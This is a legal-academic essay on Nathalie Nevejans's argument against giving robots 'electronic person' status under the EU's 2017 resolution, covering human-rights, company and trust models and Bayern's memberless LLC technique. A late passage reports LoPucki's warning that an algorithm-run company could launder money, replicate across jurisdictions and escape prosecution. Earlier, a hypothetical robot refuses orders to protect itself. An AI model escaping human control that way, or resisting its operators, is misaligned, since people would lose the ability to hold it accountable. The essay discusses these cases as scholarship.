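# Nathalie Nevejans's argument that no existing legal model can make a robot a person

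## The European Parliament's "electronic person" proposal and Nevejans's response

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. A robot with this status would itself owe compensation for the damage it caused. Nathalie Nevejans, a French scholar of private law at the Université d'Artois, has opposed the idea since 2016. She did so first in a study for the Parliament and then in an open letter to the Commission, which more than 150 experts had signed when it came out. She argues that existing law offers three models for making a robot a person (human beings, companies and trusts) and that none of them works.

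### What it means to be a person in law

Legal personality is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Whoever has it can own property, make contracts, sue, and be sued for debts. Human beings have it because they are human, and lawyers call them natural persons. Companies, associations and foundations, known as legal entities (in French, *personnes morales*), have it because legislators chose to give it to them. Everything else is a legal object. According to the World Economic Forum's *At what point should an intelligent machine be considered a ‘person’?* (2017), objects have no rights or duties but may have economic value.

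If a bakery company's delivery van knocks down a cyclist, she cannot sue the van, because it is an object. She may have a claim against the driver, but the obvious defendant is the company. If she wins, the company pays from its own account. As a rule, its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. People act for the company, with a director hiring the lawyer and an accountant making the payment, but the debt is the company's, not theirs. Gizmodo, reporting on the robot dispute, likewise noted that a company can face lawsuits and sign contracts as a single entity, while its owners and employees are protected from liability.

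Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, traces legal personhood for non-human entities to the thirteenth century, when Pope Innocent IV granted it to monasteries. At a public event described in Maastricht University's *Should robots be given legal personhood?*, many of the non-lawyers misunderstood robot personhood as treating a robot as a human being. Some warmed to the idea after the organisers explained that legislators can confer rights and obligations on anybody or anything.

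If the bakery's van drove itself and were an electronic person, the cyclist would sue the van instead of the company, and the damages would come out of funds held in the van's name.

### From the draft of 2016 to the resolution of 2017

The proposal came from the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which set up a working group on robotics and AI on 20 January 2015. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg and a former minister, chaired the group and, as rapporteur, wrote the committee's draft report, dated 31 May 2016. The Parliament cannot propose legislation, so even a successful vote would produce only a non-binding resolution, as Fortune (2016) reported that June. The Commission would then decide whether to draft a law.

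In paragraph 31 of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), Delvaux listed six solutions whose implications the Commission should explore. The first five concern money: compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, limited liability for those who pay into the fund, the choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot, and a register that links each robot to its fund. The sixth, in paragraph 31(f), is the electronic person.

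The committee also commissioned a legal study of the draft from Nevejans, who finished it in October 2016. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) praised the attempt to write liability rules for autonomous robots, but called legal personality for them "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". She read 31(f) together with other passages of the draft, including recital S, where Delvaux had called for rules on "how a machine can be held – partly or entirely – responsible". Nevejans took this as a sign that the robot itself, with no human behind it, was to be the legal actor. She also concluded that robots would acquire rights, based on the phrase "rights and duties" in recital T and the payments to robots for their services envisaged in 31(b).

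None of those passages survived unchanged. Parliament adopted its resolution on 16 February 2017, and what had been 31(f) became 59(f). Both versions concern a "specific legal status for robots" that would make electronic persons of at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones. The rest differs:

| | Draft, paragraph 31(f) | Resolution, paragraph 59(f) |
|---|---|---|
| When | No time given | "in the long run" |
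| What the status contains | "specific rights and obligations, including that of making good any damage" | "responsible for making good any damage they may cause" |
| Use for robots that decide alone or deal independently with third parties | "applying electronic personality" | "possibly applying electronic personality" |
| Which decisions count | "smart autonomous decisions" | "autonomous decisions" |

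The most important change from the draft was to what the status contains. The draft included the duty to compensate among rights and obligations that it otherwise left undefined. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) includes only that duty and drops the word "rights". Parliament did not rule rights out, though. The robot would still be a "person", and a person that pays damages needs at least some money of its own. The deletion therefore narrowed Nevejans's objection about rights but did not fully answer it.

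Parliament softened the neighbouring passages too. It removed the payments to robots from the option on the compensation fund, and changed the recital on holding a machine responsible into one on the liability of "various actors" for what robots do. Delvaux had also written that the more autonomous a robot is, the lower other parties' responsibility should be. Parliament dropped that, and added in paragraph 56 that "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human". The softer recitals already appear in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee issued on 27 January, so at least those changes came before the plenary vote. Nevejans's study may have influenced them, but several other committees had also sent in opinions by then.

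The text she attacked in 2018 was thus much milder than the one she had attacked in 2016. The "electronic person" status was still one of six options, for study only, and Parliament had deferred it to the long term.

### The case for electronic persons

Supporters point to a gap in the law, which Parliament described in the resolution's recitals. Existing rules work when a victim can trace the damage to a particular human (the manufacturer, operator, owner or user) who could have foreseen and avoided it. The EU's 1985 product liability directive helps a victim who can prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between the two. Both approaches may fail with a robot that keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

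The self-driving van in the earlier example had no defect on the day of sale, and the bakery serviced it properly. Over a year of deliveries, it learned from its own experience on the road a way of overtaking cyclists that nobody had programmed or could have predicted. The cyclist it injured cannot identify anyone who was at fault.

An electronic person would give the victim a defendant. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan whom Delcker interviewed, asked who should answer for decisions that an algorithm takes autonomously, and wanted robots to have some sort of legal personality "like companies have". Compulsory insurance, funded by the wealth that a robot accumulates while it works, could pay the claims. Lucchetti added that this does not mean the robot is conscious or can marry another robot. On the day of the vote, the Socialist member Andrejs Mamikins defended the status on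 the same ground, saying that it would make it easier to compensate victims when human responsibility "cannot be fully attributed" (European Parliament, 2017).

The strength of this case depends on the size of the gap. Parliament conceded in the same recitals that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, meaning liable even if they were not at fault. Nevejans thinks insurance would serve victims better than a new kind of person.

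Delvaux was at most a cautious advocate of the status. In a July 2016 interview with Weng (2016), *A European perspective on robot law*, she described it as something for "a second step", after rules for self-driving cars and drones. In the European Parliament's *Mady Delvaux : « Un cadre légal en matière de robotique est nécessaire »* (2017), an interview from the weeks before the vote, she spoke of a limited electronic personality, at least for cases that call for compensation, on the same principle as for companies.

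She was more specific the following year, in Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018). If a robot causes an accident and is so autonomous that no human is liable, she said, the electronic personality would be used to raise a fund for the victims. She credited the idea to several experts, among them the Paris technology lawyer Alain Bensoussan. She herself preferred risk management, which places liability on the person best placed to prevent the risk. She told Delcker that her main purpose had been to start a public debate, which might well end in the conclusion that a full electronic personality "is not a good idea".

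### The open letter of 2018

By then Nevejans had published a 1,232-page treatise on the law and ethics of civil robotics, which came out in early 2017, and she sat on COMETS, the ethics committee of France's national centre for scientific research (CNRS). In July 2024 she presented the EU's AI Act to a conference in La Rochelle in *Le règlement européen sur les systèmes d'IA* (Nevejans, 2024). She was then a professor of private law at Artois University, held a chair in responsible AI there and directed a diploma in AI ethics.

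Nevejans wrote her open letter because the Commission's first strategy paper on AI and robotics was due in April 2018. In *AI and Robotics*, an appeal for signatures, Nevejans (2018) warned colleagues that the paper might include legal personality for autonomous robots. She said she had written the letter "to fight against this drift" and had modelled it on one of Elon Musk's. RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) places the writing in March. The letter is dated 5 April, according to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), and it became public about a week later.

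The appeal had just over 100 signatories when Nevejans sent it, 156 from 14 European countries on the eve of publication, and 257 by 8 June. They included the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila, as well as lawyers, ethicists, company heads and health professionals. They may not all have accepted every step of the legal argument. A contributor to RENFORCE Blog, who signed after a seminar at Utrecht University, took a much weaker position than Nevejans, and signed because Parliament should have drafted 59(f) more cautiously and after more thorough study.

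Delvaux answered on 13 April. According to Hansens's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights, and that the experts had read only part of her report, which asked the Commission to study a legal status but did not call for creating one. She was right about the wording. Nevejans's appeal overstated the resolution by describing it as "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots". Still, Parliament had put the option under consideration by asking for a study, and Nevejans was writing while the Commission was still drafting.

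The Commission published its document on 25 April. Pagallo (2018) observed in *Apples, oranges, robots* that the document did not mention electronic personhood. The letter had been public for less than two weeks by then, so it is hard to tell whether it influenced the document.

In their short letter, Nevejans and her co-signatories support European rules on robotics but criticize 59(f). They first argue that the proposal rests on the mistaken belief that nobody could prove liability for damage by self-learning robots. They say this belief comes from overestimating the machines, partly because of science fiction and sensational press coverage. They then argue that legal personality for a robot is "inappropriate whatever the legal status envisaged", as translated in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, and consider three legal models in turn.

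The natural-person model derives the robot's status from that of human beings. The signatories argue that the robot would then hold human rights, which would contradict the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union and the European Convention on Human Rights. The legal-entity model derives the status from that of companies and similar bodies. It presupposes human beings who represent and direct the entity, and in their view a robot has none. Under the trust model, a trustee would hold and manage assets for the robot's benefit, as in the English trust, the French *fiducie* or the German *Treuhand*. The signatories consider this model extremely complex and deny that it would solve the problem of liability. They add that it would still ultimately need a human being as trustee.

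Nevejans had made arguments similar to the first two in her 2016 discussion of legal personality, but had not included the trust. All three arguments concern existing legal models. The letter contains no separate argument against a new status designed for robots, although 59(f) refers to "creating a specific legal status" and Parliament had raised the possibility of a new legal category in the recitals.

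## The natural-person model: human rights for robots and the EU Charter

When the open letter became public, Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, put its first objection in the headline. That objection concerns the natural-person model and has four steps:

1. If the law derived a robot's status from that of human beings, the robot would hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity, integrity, remuneration and citizenship.
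2. A robot with these rights would come into direct confrontation with the rights of humans.
3. Its status would therefore be contrary to the Charter and to the European Convention on Human Rights.
4. So the law cannot derive a robot's status from that of human beings.

The Charter is the EU's own list of rights. Koops, Di Carlo and colleagues (2013) explain in *Robotic Technologies and Fundamental Rights* that the Treaty of Lisbon gave it the same legal force as the EU's treaties. The Convention dates from 1950 and belongs to the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation whose court sits in Strasbourg.

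Step 1 is nearly true by definition, because human beings have human rights and a status copied from theirs would include those rights. But the European Parliament had not proposed copying that status. The adopted paragraph 59(f) mentions only the duty to pay for damage. Where the resolution mentions dignity, Parliament wants designers to preserve the dignity "of the individual", especially in care and medicine.

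Nevejans noted in 2016 that the draft report's proposal had a purely practical aim, to make robots liable, and did not rest on any likeness between robots and people. She contrasted it with the case made by campaigners for the legal personality of animals, who point to consciousness and suffering. Her first objection therefore counts against the actual proposal only if a status designed for paying damages would still give robots human rights.

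### The rights a robot might claim

In the 2016 study, Nevejans listed rights that a robot might receive, which were life (meaning that nobody may destroy the robot), dignity, equality with humans, retirement and pay. The letter keeps dignity and pay, and adds integrity and citizenship. After the study and before the letter, Saudi Arabia announced that it was granting citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, which may explain why the letter includes citizenship.

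Nevejans also gives three examples of robots that might already count as autonomous under the draft. A robot in a hostile environment might refuse to cross a zone where it risked damage. An agricultural robot might demand leave. A care robot might demand a salary before it started looking after an elderly person. Nevejans asks why anyone would buy such machines, and why employers would not keep using people instead. She concludes that robot rights could destroy the new market.

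These examples show that robot rights would be bad for business, but not that they would be illegal. They are also hard to reconcile with her own description of the robot, two paragraphs earlier, as "a carcass devoid of consciousness, feelings, thoughts or its own will". Somebody would have to program such a robot to demand a holiday, or demand one on its behalf.

Nevejans takes a different line on conscious machines, which might make such demands for themselves. Accepting that a machine can be conscious, she writes, "would oblige humankind to respect a robot's basic rights". She doubts that anyone could detect consciousness in a machine, since it is already hard to prove in a human being. She also fears that conscious robots would be stronger, faster, more intelligent and almost immortal, and that humanity in its current form would collapse. She therefore leaves open the possibility that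 a machine could deserve rights, but wants to prevent such a machine by strictly regulating any research that might make robots conscious.

In *Les robots-androïdes, de quels droits fondamentaux ?*, Slama, a law professor in Grenoble, compares this fear to that of the American slave states, which refused rights to slaves partly because they were afraid of being outnumbered and losing power. Slama also reports two further views that Nevejans holds about androids, meaning robots built to resemble people. The first is that fundamental rights are "all or nothing", so an android with any of them must have them all. The second is that once the law had made an android a person, refusing it those rights would be morally dishonest. Slama agrees with the second view but not the first, arguing that legislators could adapt an android's rights to what it is, since it runs on electricity, may not feel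 pain and has a memory that others can erase.

Legislators can limit an electronic person to the rights a defendant needs only if rights can be granted separately. Otherwise, even a modest form of electronic personhood would lead to a right to dignity and a pension.

### What the Charter grants, and to whom

Nevejans and her co-signatories do not name any article of the Charter, so the analysis starts with the wording that identifies who holds each right. The Court of Justice of the EU examined that wording in a case about an energy company called DEB.

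DEB, a company, wanted to sue the German state but could not pay the court costs in advance. German law refused legal aid to companies unless the case served the public interest. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CJEU Case C-279/09 / Judgment* (2010), the judges held that a company can rely on Article 47, the right to an effective remedy and a fair hearing. They left it to the German court to decide whether DEB should get the aid. One of their reasons was that the German version of Article 47 uses the word *Person*, while many other articles, including 1, 2, 3 and 6, use *Mensch*, a human being. They treated this only as a possible indication that Article 47 does not exclude companies. In the European Union's *Charta Grundrechte EU* (2010), for example, the right to liberty in Article 6 belongs to *jeder Mensch* and the right to private life in Article 7 to *jede Person*.

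Dignity (Article 1) and integrity (Article 3) are both rights of the *Mensch*. Article 3 protects body and mind, and bans the sale of human body parts and the reproductive cloning of human beings. A robot does not hold these rights today and would not acquire them just because a new law called it a person; legislators would have to grant them.

The letter's claim about pay has little support in the Charter, which contains no general right to a wage. Article 23 requires equality between women and men in work and pay, and Article 31 entitles "every worker" to decent conditions, rest periods and paid annual leave. Since *Lawrie-Blum* (1986), the Court of Justice has defined a worker as a person who performs services under someone else's direction in return for remuneration. The farm robot would therefore need a salary, which the Charter does not guarantee, before it could claim leave.

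The Charter mainly binds the EU's institutions, as Koops and colleagues point out, and binds the member states only when they implement EU law. Most Charter rights would therefore give a robot a claim against public authorities, not against the farmer who owns it. Paid leave is an exception. In *Max-Planck*, seven months after the letter, the Court of Justice allowed workers to invoke that right against a private employer.

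Citizenship is the weakest item on the list. Neither the Charter nor the Convention gives anyone a right to become a citizen. Articles 39 to 46 of the Charter deal mostly with what citizens may do, such as vote in European and local elections or live in another member state. EU citizenship belongs to nationals of the member states, and each state decides who its nationals are. A robot would first need, say, French nationality, which an EU law on electronic persons would not give it. Three of these articles, on access to documents, complaints to the Ombudsman and petitions to Parliament, also cover legal entities with a registered office in the EU. The drafters could therefore have extended voting rights beyond human beings too, but they did not.

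### Contradiction, conflict or dilution

Step 3 of the objection is ambiguous. Read literally, it means that a law giving robots human rights would breach some provision of the Charter or the Convention, but it is hard to say which. Articles 1 and 3 require the EU to protect people, and it can still do so while protecting something else as well. In the DEB case, the Court of Justice of the European Union recalled that EU law may give more protection than the Convention.

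The one real contradiction is with Article 5 of the Charter, which forbids slavery. If the law gave a robot the full status of a human being, nobody could own it, which would be inconvenient for its manufacturer. Slama reports a related objection from the French jurist Grégoire Loiseau, that a robot with legal personality would still be somebody's property, and so half person and half thing. Even so, the Charter would forbid owning a robot with full human status, not granting it that status.

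The claims of robots might also conflict with those of people. In Section 4.1 of the 2016 study, Nevejans uses the Charter to protect people from robots. She calls human dignity the source of all the principles that protect people from harm. From it she derives a right to refuse care by a robot, for instance when an elderly person cannot bear being fed by a machine, even if it does them no physical harm. She invokes the right to liberty in Article 6 when discussing a security robot that restrains a burglar and a household robot that stops an alcoholic from drinking. Her general principle is that a human being must always be able to make a robot obey, though the robot should first warn of any danger and may refuse only when an order could endanger third parties.

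Nevejans does not allow a robot to refuse an order for its own sake, as the robot at the edge of the dangerous zone does in her earlier example. If that robot had a right to integrity, its operator would lose part of the authority that she thinks people must keep.

A third meaning is that human dignity would be worth less if machines had it too. Nevejans warned in 2016 that an electronic person would blur the line between the human and the inhuman, and that "humankind would likely be demoted to the rank of a machine". She does not explain how giving robots dignity would reduce that of humans. Jean-René Binet, another French jurist whom Slama cites, suggests that if intelligence and autonomy become the main grounds for personality, people who have less of either may find their own status in question. This worry is serious if robots become persons because they are intelligent, but less serious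 if their status exists to pay compensation. Companies become legal persons by registration, and nobody has concluded that humans are worth less because they are not registered.

Of the three, conflict fits Nevejans best. It matches the letter's talk of confrontation, and section 4.1 gives examples. But it does not establish step 3, because rights often conflict without either being contrary to the Charter. Courts weigh a newspaper's freedom of expression against a politician's privacy, for example, and Article 52 allows proportionate limits on most rights. Judges could put people before robots in every case. The conflicts support a more modest objection, that legislators would be creating them on purpose for the benefit of machines that, in her view, cannot benefit from anything.

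The letter is so brief on this point that even a signatory, writing for RENFORCE Blog, had to guess at the grounds for the claim. The signatory supposed there were two: robots do not share the history and philosophy behind human rights, and their rights might restrict those of natural persons.

### Does the word "person" bring rights with it?

Companies count against the "all or nothing" view, because they have legal personality and some fundamental rights but neither human dignity nor the vote. The DEB ruling is one example under the Charter. Under the Convention, the Strasbourg court held in *Société Colas Est v France* (2002) that the right to respect for one's "home" can extend to a company's business premises. French inspectors had searched the offices of road-building companies without a court's permission. The Convention's first protocol also protects the possessions of "every natural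 or legal person". Koops and colleagues prefer the term "fundamental rights" to "human rights" because such rights may apply to legal entities and perhaps, one day, to machines capable of moral reasoning.

The bakery's self-driving van could be an electronic person with very few rights. It would need to own the money it used to pay the cyclist, and it should have a fair hearing before a court took that money away, but it would not need retirement rights.

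Supporters of robot personality also deny that they want more than this, though not always consistently. Alain Bensoussan, the Paris lawyer whom Delvaux credited with the idea, answered the letter in *Planète Robots*, a magazine he publishes. In *Réflexions sur la personne robot*, he quoted the objection about human rights and replied that a separate status for robots was in no way meant to make the intelligent machine the equal of man. But two years later, in an interview in the same magazine, *Il est temps de doter les robots d’une raison d’être* (2020), he called for rights and obligations that would liken robots "more or less" to natural persons. He also invoked natural law, the idea that some rights follow from a being's own nature, to justify protecting future robots from mistreatment. He called for "dignity by design" as well, but by this he meant building robots that respect dignity,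 freedom and privacy.

Bensoussan's change of tone illustrates Nevejans's best answer to all these replies, which is that a status created to impose one duty may attract rights too, because legal personality covers both. In the 2016 study she argued that the status would "unavoidably" have unwanted legal consequences, whatever its purpose. Parliament's milder wording did not change her mind. In *Comment protéger l'homme face aux robots ?* (Nevejans 2017), written after the vote, she maintained that legal personality would in no case be an appropriate solution.

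Others have described how the drift might happen. Audit (2024), in *Faut-il conférer la personnalité juridique aux (robots) androïdes ?*, accepts that personality is a legal technique that legislators can use for rivers and companies. But he thinks it also involves a value judgment, because granting it means recognising that an entity has interests of its own. If a humanlike machine became a legal person, it might in the long run irresistibly attract elements of human personality, and society might force the change on reluctant lawyers. The roboticist Raja Chatila, one of the letter's signatories, made a similar case to French legislators in October 2018, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition du Pr Raja Chatila* (2018). He said that rights usually protect something, and that people who confuse a machine with a human being will fairly easily want to protect it. He cited Sophia's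 citizenship as a sign of a slippery slope.

The history of companies supports part of this argument. Judges gave companies rights that legislators had not had in mind when creating them, such as the right to a "home" and to apply for legal aid. They did so one case at a time, which is roughly the process Nevejans fears. But judges have not given companies human dignity, and Audit and Chatila are both talking about machines that look and behave like people. Few people are likely to campaign for dignity for machines that don't, such as delivery vans. The risk that robots will gradually gain human rights is therefore real for androids but slight for most of the robots that cause accidents, and 59(f) does not distinguish between them.

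Lawyers at Utrecht University also raised doubts when they discussed the letter at a seminar on 28 May 2018. According to RENFORCE Blog, Janneke Gerards saw fundamental conceptual difficulties in granting rights to robots, even if people wanted to. The blog's author added that, at least in human thinking, responsibility should also entail certain rights, which is close to Nevejans's point about the word "person".

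Sybe de Vries asked whether the EU had the power to create such a status. The most likely legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws when the internal market requires it. De Vries thought Article 114 might one day provide that basis, but that an entirely new civil-law regime for robots would be difficult to achieve. If the EU lacks the power, the Charter cannot supply it. Koops and colleagues note that, under the EU treaties, the Charter's provisions do not extend the Union's competences.

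## The company and trust models: must a human stand behind every legal entity?

Companies are the obvious precedent for an electronic person, because they are not human but can own property and go to court. Nevejans rejects the precedent, arguing that people run every company. In the 2016 study, she argues that legal personality for a robot makes no sense whether or not a human being stands behind it.

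### The dilemma in the 2016 study

Nevejans begins by tracing the word "person" to the Latin *persona*, a mask, citing Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). In her view, a company needs somebody behind it, as a mask needs a wearer. A legal entity's personality, unlike a human being's, is a fiction. The entity can act only because somebody represents it, and without a representative it is "a mere empty shell".

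If a human did stand behind the robot, they would represent the electronic person as a director represents a company, and the robot's personality would be a fiction like the company's. Nevejans calls this result pointless, because legislators would have created a sophisticated legal device for a machine while a human still did all the legal work.

If no human stands behind the robot, the robot itself must be the legal actor, which is how Nevejans read the Parliament's draft. She asks how a machine without consciousness or will could be one. She thinks no robot can yet act in law "without a human being pulling its strings", and that this will probably remain true for many years. She doubts it could change within the ten to fifteen years for which the draft wanted to legislate.

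Hobbes supports Nevejans's argument less than she suggests. In the chapter she cites, he writes that a rector, a master or an overseer can represent a church, a hospital or a bridge, although these things cannot authorise anyone, so the authority has to come from their owners or governors. That supports her view that a thing needs a human to act for it. But Hobbes also saw a purpose in representing a bridge, since somebody has to maintain it.

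### The open letter and the trust

The 2018 letter reduces the dilemma to one sentence about companies. In UP' Magazine's translation, the model implies natural persons behind the entity "to represent and direct it", which "is not the case for a robot". The signatories do not explain why a robot could not have a human representative. Every robot on sale has an owner or will soon have one, and legislators could make the owner its representative. The sentence makes sense only if we assume, as the study does, that an electronic person is meant to take the human's place.

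Under the trust model, the bakery might pay money to a bank, which would hold it as trustee for the self-driving van and use it to meet claims. The signatories object that trusts are complex, require specialised skills and leave the question of liability unsolved. Their main objection is that a human being would still have to act as trustee. They reject the company model for the opposite reason, that a robot has no human behind it.

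Complexity is a weak reason to reject the trust model, since banks and law firms manage trusts every day. The point about liability is better, because a trust sets money aside but does not determine whether anyone is liable to the cyclist for the way the van overtakes.

A trust cannot turn the robot into a person, for a further reason that the signatories do not raise. An English private trust generally needs a beneficiary who can enforce it, and a van that is not yet a person cannot enforce anything. The trust could instead benefit the van's future victims, but then the van would not need legal personality.

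### Animals, companies and the robot that asks

Between the study and the letter, Nevejans developed her comparison with companies. *Les problèmes juridiques posés par la robotique et l'IA* (Nevejans, 2017), her slides for a July 2017 AI conference in Caen, goes through possible reasons for giving a robot legal personality. One is its likeness to human beings. She replies that animals have a stronger case, yet French law gives them no legal personality and still treats them as things, even though it describes them as sentient. Robots do not feel or suffer, she argues, and a humanlike appearance only causes confusion.

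Another possible reason for making robots legal persons is that legislators have already given legal personality to things that are neither human nor alive. On this point, Nevejans quotes a May 2017 opinion by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. The committee rejected the comparison with the limited liability of companies because, it said, a natural person is always ultimately responsible.

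If "responsible" means having to pay, the committee was wrong. As a rule, no human being has to cover the debts that a limited company cannot pay, unless a director has breached their own duties. The claim is more plausible if it means that some human being makes the company's decisions. Nevejans also put it this way in her 2017 article, where she wrote that legal entities are a fiction and that human beings always animate them.

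As an exception, Nevejans would consider legal personality for a robot that asked for it on its own account, to exercise its rights in its own interest. The robot would have to show that it was another kind of being, for instance through consciousness, sensitivity, love or art. A company meets none of these criteria and does not have to, because people act for it. Nevejans thus recognises that something that is not human could qualify for legal personality either because people run it or because it has a mind of its own.

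### What an entity does when people run it

A robot entity could be useful even with a human behind it, as almost every company is. Forming a company separates a baker's savings from the bakery's debts, lets several people invest without each risking everything they own, and allows the business to outlive its founder. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, argues that legal personality has historically served such practical purposes and has not depended on consciousness or moral agency.

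A robot entity could hold a fund for the van, out of reach of the bakery's other creditors, and the cyclist would know whom to sue. But the bakery can already get both benefits by setting up a subsidiary that owns a single van. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court considered a taxi business whose owner had allegedly divided his fleet among ten corporations, with two cabs each. The court refused to hold him personally liable on the injured pedestrian's complaint as drafted.

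Nevejans would therefore do better to argue that the electronic person is redundant. Its supporters would then have to name something it could do that a subsidiary could not.

The work of the Paris lawyer Alain Bensoussan suggests an answer. In Lexing's 2019 article *Une approche européenne de l'I.A. centrée sur l'éthique et l'humain*, he calls the company the most relevant and intelligible parallel for a "robot personality". He argues that lawyers in the nineteenth century gave pooled investments a legal personality separate from each investor's, and that they could now do the same for robots, each with a name, an identifier, an IP address and assets of its own.

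Two years later, in an interview with Rozenfeld (2021) in *IA : pour un droit de rupture*, Bensoussan explained how liability would work. The robot would be liable much as a legal entity is, and its own insurance would compensate the victim without proof of fault, as car insurance does for pedestrians. His reason is the robot's autonomy. Two self-driving cars from the same manufacturer will behave differently if one learns in London and the other in Mexico City, so he considers it arbitrary to treat the manufacturer as the author of what they do. He accepts doing so only as an interim measure.

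The strongest version of this scheme does not need the robot to manage its own affairs. Courts already hold a bakery liable for what its employees do at work. A statute could similarly make the van's own fund liable for what the van does, and leave an insurer or administrator to handle the claim. A human would stand behind the entity, as Nevejans requires, and the entity would still have a purpose, because it would cover harm that nobody could trace to a particular person's mistake. An ordinary subsidiary would not automatically cover such harm, since in many legal systems a claimant must still prove fault or a defect.

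This answers the charge of pointlessness, but only narrowly. The benefit comes from the rule that the fund must pay, and legislators could impose the same rule on the owner's insurer without calling the van a person. Bensoussan's list of the robot's attributes also includes assets but nobody to manage them, and Nevejans would look for that person first.

Foundations and rivers are a closer model for a robot than companies are, because they have no shareholders and don't serve an owner as a subsidiary serves its parent company. A foundation is a body of assets devoted to a purpose, such as paying for scholarships. New Zealand's Parliament gave the Whanganui River legal personality in 2017.

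Yet people act for both. A foundation has a board, and the river has an office of two guardians, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. The statute calls this office the river's "human face". Baeyaert also observes that people or institutions govern companies and rivers. These cases support Nevejans's claim that legal entities act through human beings, but they count against her claim that personality is pointless when humans must act for the entity, because the guardians can defend the river even against its neighbours and the state. If, as she believes, nothing matters to a robot, its guardian would have no comparable interest to defend.

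### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has challenged the idea that a human must direct every legal entity. His example is the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American business form. Its owners are called members, and a private contract, the operating agreement, sets its internal rules. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes a technique with four steps, which would work as follows for the van:

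1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it takes whatever actions the van's software determines.
3. The founder transfers the van, and any rights in its software, to the LLC.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members left.

The LLC can now own the van, pay for repairs, and sue or be sued. The software is still the property of the company whose decisions it makes, and has not become a person. Bayern (2019), *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, a short summary for an Oxford law blog, claims only that software can get basic legal personhood "or at least a very close surrogate of it".

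People would still work for such a company. A mechanic would service the van and a lawyer would appear in court. Bayern suggests hiring a lawyer at the outset, with the power only to respond to lawsuits. The letter's phrase "represent and direct" combines two functions. Under this arrangement, the lawyer would represent the company without any human directing it.

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, Scherer (2018) makes the main legal objection, that an LLC stops being one when its last member leaves. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that this definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute lets an LLC survive without members in some circumstances. Virginia even allows people to form an LLC before it has any members.

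Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute on which several states have based their own, an LLC by default dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that the founder can change this period in the operating agreement. Even if the rule applied, he adds, dissolution would only begin the winding-up, which can last for years. But a company in winding-up exists to settle its affairs, so this second reply does little to show that the van could keep delivering bread.

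Scherer argues more broadly that judges would find the result absurd. Bayern replies that the question would reach them only after the company had done business with many people. He imagines a robot's LLC that buys a house for $350,000 and owns it for eight months before the neighbours find out and object. A judge who declared the LLC dissolved would have to decide who got the house, and Bayern sees no injustice that would justify dissolving the company.

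Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions. But statutes that let a company go without members temporarily, either between members or before the first one joins, do not clearly allow a company that will never have any. No court had settled the matter when he wrote in 2019. He discussed a lawsuit only as a hypothetical, and expected questions such as who could sue to remain unanswered until these structures existed in practice.

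The founder can avoid this difficulty by forming two LLCs, making each the sole member of the other, and withdrawing from both. Each company then has a member, so the 90-day period never starts. Bayern also describes an LLC with 1,000 scattered members, where any change to the company needs the agreement of 990 and 20 have been paid to vote no. This company would have many human members, but none of them could direct it.

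In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018), a law professor at UCLA, doubts that American statutes permit an LLC with no members, but accepts the arrangement in which two companies own each other. LoPucki also tested whether a Delaware corporation needs human directors by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate states that it has no board and that an LLC manages it. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter. This is some evidence that the statute doesn't require human directors, but accepting a filing is not the same as ruling on a dispute, and LoPucki had not handed the corporation over to software.

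LoPucki regards a company under the sole control of an algorithm as a serious danger. It could open bank accounts, sign leases and launder money through people it hired. Prosecutors could not threaten its controller with prison, and the algorithm could form copies of the company in other jurisdictions. Founders might also use such companies to escape liability for what their software did. Nevejans similarly suspected in 2017 that the only point of making robots liable was to relieve manufacturers of liability. Bayern had argued that an algorithm gains little from such a company, because one willing human can already do as much for it. LoPucki replies that a human collaborator can be frightened, shamed or arrested.

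LoPucki agrees with Nevejans that people should not create such entities, but the warning counts against her argument because it makes sense only if people could create them. Nobody would need to prevent a company with no human in control from laundering money if it were "a mere empty shell".

Her argument has more support in Europe, where she meant it to apply. German law requires the managing directors of a GmbH, the usual private company, to be natural persons, and UK law requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Bayern, Burri and colleagues have examined how similar techniques would work under German, Swiss and UK law. But legislators chose these rules and could choose differently for robots, so the rules do not show that an entity without a human director is inconceivable.

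According to Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that prevent courts and agencies from recognising artificial intelligence as a person. It is unclear whether such a ban would stop Bayern's technique, in which the legal person is an LLC and the software is its property.

### AI agents and the authority to act

In 2016, when few machines did anything complicated for long without help, Nevejans wrote that no robot could take part in legal life without a human controlling it. AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes systems that can plan and act "with little or no human oversight". Nevejans also doubted that a machine could become a legal actor within ten to fifteen years, a period that ends between 2026 and 2031.

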